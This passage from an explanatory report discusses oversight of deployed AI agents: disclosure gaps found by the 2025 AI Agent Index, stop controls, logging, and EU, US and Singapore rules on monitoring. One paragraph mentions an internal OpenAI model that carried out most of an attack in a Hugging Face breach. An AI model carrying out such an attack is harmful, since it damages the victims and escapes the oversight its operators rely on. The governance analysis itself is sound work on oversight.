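The participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described the same shortages in other fields, and some pointed to incentives. One said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring into a product unless customers will pay for it. Another reported that compliance procedures can delay a field study by months, so rules meant to improve oversight can also delay it. Because the workshops collected opinions, they can't establish how common these problems are, but they suggest that monitoring is unlikely to get enough money unless someone is responsible for requesting it.

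### What developers disclose to deployers

An owner who uses another company's agent depends on the information and controls that company provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public information and comments from developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share was highest, at 66%, for platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

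| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it acts by itself | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on tests by outsiders | 23 |

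A lack of public information doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Business customers may also receive documents that aren't public. Some products have probably changed since 2025, so the results are more useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier than as a description of current products.

On some business platforms, the customer can stop an agent only by stopping all agents or withdrawing the whole deployment. A company running a refund agent and an order-tracking agent on such a platform would have to shut down both to stop a wrong refund, so its staff would hesitate to intervene.

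Some responsibilities can also end up with neither company. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets customers build agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use it, and customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. The refund shop's owner should therefore make sure before launch that the contract covers notice of model changes, access to complete traces, a way to stop a single agent, and a contact who answers at night.

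### Which rules bind a deployer

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a named person, but only for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't require a single owner with a budget, but a company would struggle to comply without deciding who does the work.

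Articles 14, 72 and 73 mainly concern providers. Under Article 14, they must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting data on how a system performs after it reaches the market. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner for deaths and widespread harm.

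A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys. Deciding shop refunds isn't on the list, so Article 26 probably won't apply to the refund agent even then. It could apply if the same company used an agent to choose whom to hire.

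| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Date | Does it require particular people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for human oversight |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 72 and 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | No |
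| US memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | April 2025 | Yes, a chief AI officer for each agency |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, because it is voluntary | January 2026 | It recommends assigning responsibility |
| NIST's report on monitoring | Nobody | March 2026 | No |

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the internal model that carried out most of the attack. If that reading is correct, the duty may not cover incidents caused by models still in testing. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI doesn't describe as internal-only.

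In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office binds federal agencies but not private companies. It includes requirements for continuous monitoring, as Rao and colleagues note. For high-impact uses, meaning those with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, agencies must also test systems before deployment and provide for human oversight. They had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, but having one official for a whole agency is very different from having an owner who reads a particular system's alerts.

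Private companies in the United States may still have to account for their agents after an incident. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish their agents' traces and the engineers' instructions.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI addresses deployers more directly than the other guidance does. It advises organisations to allocate responsibility for an agent clearly, both internally and with outside suppliers, and to choose points at which a person must approve an action. The framework creates no new legal duty. NIST's report describes the difficulties of monitoring but gives no guidance on organising it, so a US organisation that wants a named owner with a budget has to appoint one on its own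 initiative.
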